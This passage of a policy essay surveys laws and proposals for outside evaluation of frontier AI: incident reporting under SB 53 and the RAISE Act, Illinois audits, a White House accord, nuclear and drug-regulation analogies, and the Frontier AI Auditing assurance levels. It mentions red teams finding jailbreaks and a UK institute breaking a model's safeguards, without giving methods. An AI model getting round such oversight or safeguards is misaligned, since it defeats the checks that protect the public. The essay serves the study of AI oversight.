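A developer could comply with the part of the law on third parties without promising much. Anthropic's policy provides for external evaluations "as appropriate", and Google DeepMind's framework uses the same phrase. The Frontier Model Forum also recommends outside assessments "where appropriate". A published framework with this wording describes the developer's approach, as the law requires, but lets the developer decide case by case whether to use outside evaluators.

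SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar to California's law but sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. A jailbreak that a red team finds before anyone uses it to cause harm would generally not count as a critical incident in California. California requires developers to give the public a way to contact them, but they don't have to answer someone who uses it to report a jailbreak.

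Illinois goes further with SB 315, which requires large developers to hire a third party each year for "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". The audit checks whether the company has met its legal obligations, and it need not include an attack on the model. An auditor could confirm that a developer ran every test in its framework even if the tests were too weak to find anything. But an outsider will at least compare the company's promises with its records, which no one can do from a system card alone.

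No federal law yet requires any of this. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites the FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced on July 23, 2026, whose full title includes "Independent Evaluation, and Reporting". In the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to have an "independent external auditor or evaluator" assess their safety practices, according to NPR. Companies had already pledged to support external red-teaming in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced at a summit in Seoul in 2024, according to Tech Policy Press.

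The accord has had some effect. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, and presented this as meeting its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes the blog *Don't Worry About the Vase*, accepts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this is plausible and praises the choice of assessors. But he points out that OpenAI's chief executive promised in September to give evaluators the same access as employees, and that these agreements fall short of that. Because the pledge is voluntary, no regulator can require OpenAI to close the gap.

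### Reactors and medicines

In older industries, the law often settles questions that AI developers still negotiate with each evaluator. Two useful comparisons are nuclear power, where inspectors examine how a company runs a plant, and medicines, where a regulator decides whether a product can go on sale.

Under 10 C.F.R. § 50.70, one of the precedents that Charnock, Williams and colleagues cite, US nuclear plant operators must let Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspectors examine their premises, records and activities, and must provide rent-free office space. Inspectors assigned to a plant get the same immediate access as regular employees, provided they follow the security and radiation rules, and staff may not tell others that an inspector has arrived. By contrast, METR and Redwood Research could not query the model involved when they investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI.

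The NRC also decides what to inspect. If it finds a violation and issues a formal notice, the operator normally has to reply in writing, often within 20 days. The reply must explain the cause, the steps taken and planned, and when the plant will fully comply, and the public can usually read it. In the Belfer study's terms, every such notice would produce a specific response attributed to the finding. If the problem is serious enough, the NRC can order the plant to shut down.

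Drug companies run and pay for most of the tests of their own products, much as AI developers do. But the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can stop a trial in people before it begins, and its regulations describe what makes a study adequate and well controlled. Its reviewers receive detailed trial data and can reanalyse it, and its inspectors can visit the factories and the clinics that ran the trials. A company can't sell a new drug until the FDA approves it. If the evidence is not good enough, the FDA sends the company a letter listing the deficiencies it must resolve before approval.

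OpenAI released GPT-5.5 although the UK institute had broken its safeguards and could not verify the repair. Under the current rules, the institute could only report that it had no evidence that the repair worked. Rules like the FDA's would have required OpenAI to supply that evidence, and the missing retest would have been a reason to delay the release.

The comparison with medicines is limited because a developer can change a model's filters overnight, while a drug stays the same after its trial. Clinical trials also take years, and a similar process for every model would probably finish after the model was obsolete. Nuclear inspection may be a better precedent for AI because inspectors return regularly and look at the whole organisation, so they don't depend on the plant staying exactly as it was when tested. However, AI evaluators have nothing comparable to the inspectors' decades of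 experience of how reactors fail.

### The Frontier AI Auditing proposal

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal by Miles Brundage and more than 40 co-authors, tries to adapt such practices to AI. It defines an audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would need secure access to information the company does not publish. A red-team evaluation could supply some of the evidence, but the auditor would also examine the company's computing hardware, its information security and how it makes safety decisions.

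The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. The proposal grades audits by how much confidence they justify, on a scale of AI Assurance Levels (AALs) from 1 to 4. At AAL-1, the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. At AAL-2, auditors use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the organisation more broadly. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

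Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 in the near term for the leading ones. They think AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. Readers would learn more from a level on this scale than from the phrase "externally tested". If they saw "AAL-1", they would know that the auditor had taken much of the company's account on trust.

The proposal also addresses safeguards that change after a test. An audit's conclusions would state the conditions under which they hold, and would lapse automatically when those conditions no longer applied. If a developer replaced a filter, for example, it could no longer cite an audit that depended on the old one. Automated checks would look for such changes between the deeper reviews, and a new release or a serious incident would trigger another review.

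To keep auditors honest, the proposal calls for accreditation and an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke it, modelled on the body that oversees the accountants of US public companies. The proposal would also protect good-faith researchers from legal action and have governments require audits when they buy AI for sensitive uses such as defence. Many of the co-authors work for organisations that audit or evaluate AI and could gain from such rules. The paper states that its listed authors do not necessarily agree with every claim in it.

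The proposal mostly sets out how auditors should reach and report their conclusions. Charnock, Williams and colleagues are more specific about what a company must do next, although they write about embedded assessments, not audits in general. A named senior employee would be accountable for the response, and the company would publish which recommendations it intends to adopt and report on its progress. Serious problems that remained unresolved would go to the board, and eventually to a government body. A published list like this would have let the Belfer researchers record many responses they may have missed.

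### Objections to mandatory outside testing

Outside audits take up the time of both evaluators and the company's safety staff, and they can delay other safety work. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* lists cost among the main drawbacks, along with security risks and damage to a company's reputation, and suggests that practices from other industries could partly reduce these drawbacks. Standard contracts would help, since evaluators now often negotiate terms from scratch. California limits the heaviest duties to developers with over $500 million in revenue, which should be able to afford an annual audit. The shortage of qualified people is harder to solve with money, and a rushed mandate could produce many superficial audits.

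Every outsider with deep access could leak a trade secret or a dangerous method. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, consulted 39 experts, some of them from AI companies, and developed a matrix that matches types of access to their security risks, so that not every evaluator needs the most sensitive kind. Kalkar and colleagues would vary who sees the results. The developer and an oversight body would get the full findings, a business that uses the model would get only what concerns its own system, and the public would get a structured statement of the evaluation's scope, overall result and limitations. Nuclear inspectors also handle sensitive information, so secrecy seems a better argument for vetting evaluators than for keeping them out.

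The most serious objection is that the testing methods are immature. A legal duty to pass a poor test might do more harm than having no test, because it could give customers false confidence and encourage developers to prepare for that test alone. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is difficult to ensure that results "tell us much outside of the specific settings" of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, thinks evaluations are becoming less accurate as systems become more complex.

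But immature testing methods are a better argument against requiring safety certificates than against requiring access or disclosure. Even with imperfect tests, a law can require a developer to give testers access, publish how many attempts the testers made and respond to their findings, without requiring anyone to declare the model safe. A regulator could later add pass marks for the harms that evaluators have learned to measure reliably.

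Some critics of the evaluation industry think even this would rest on the wrong premise. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, an essay from within the campaign group ControlAI, argues that evaluations move the burden of proof away from AI companies and that the evaluators are not truly independent of them. If outsiders must demonstrate a danger before anyone restricts a model, every test that fails to find one favours release. The FDA instead requires a company to show that its drug is safe and effective. AI law could place the same burden on developers and still use evaluations, but developers would then have to show that their tests were strong enough to find important faults.
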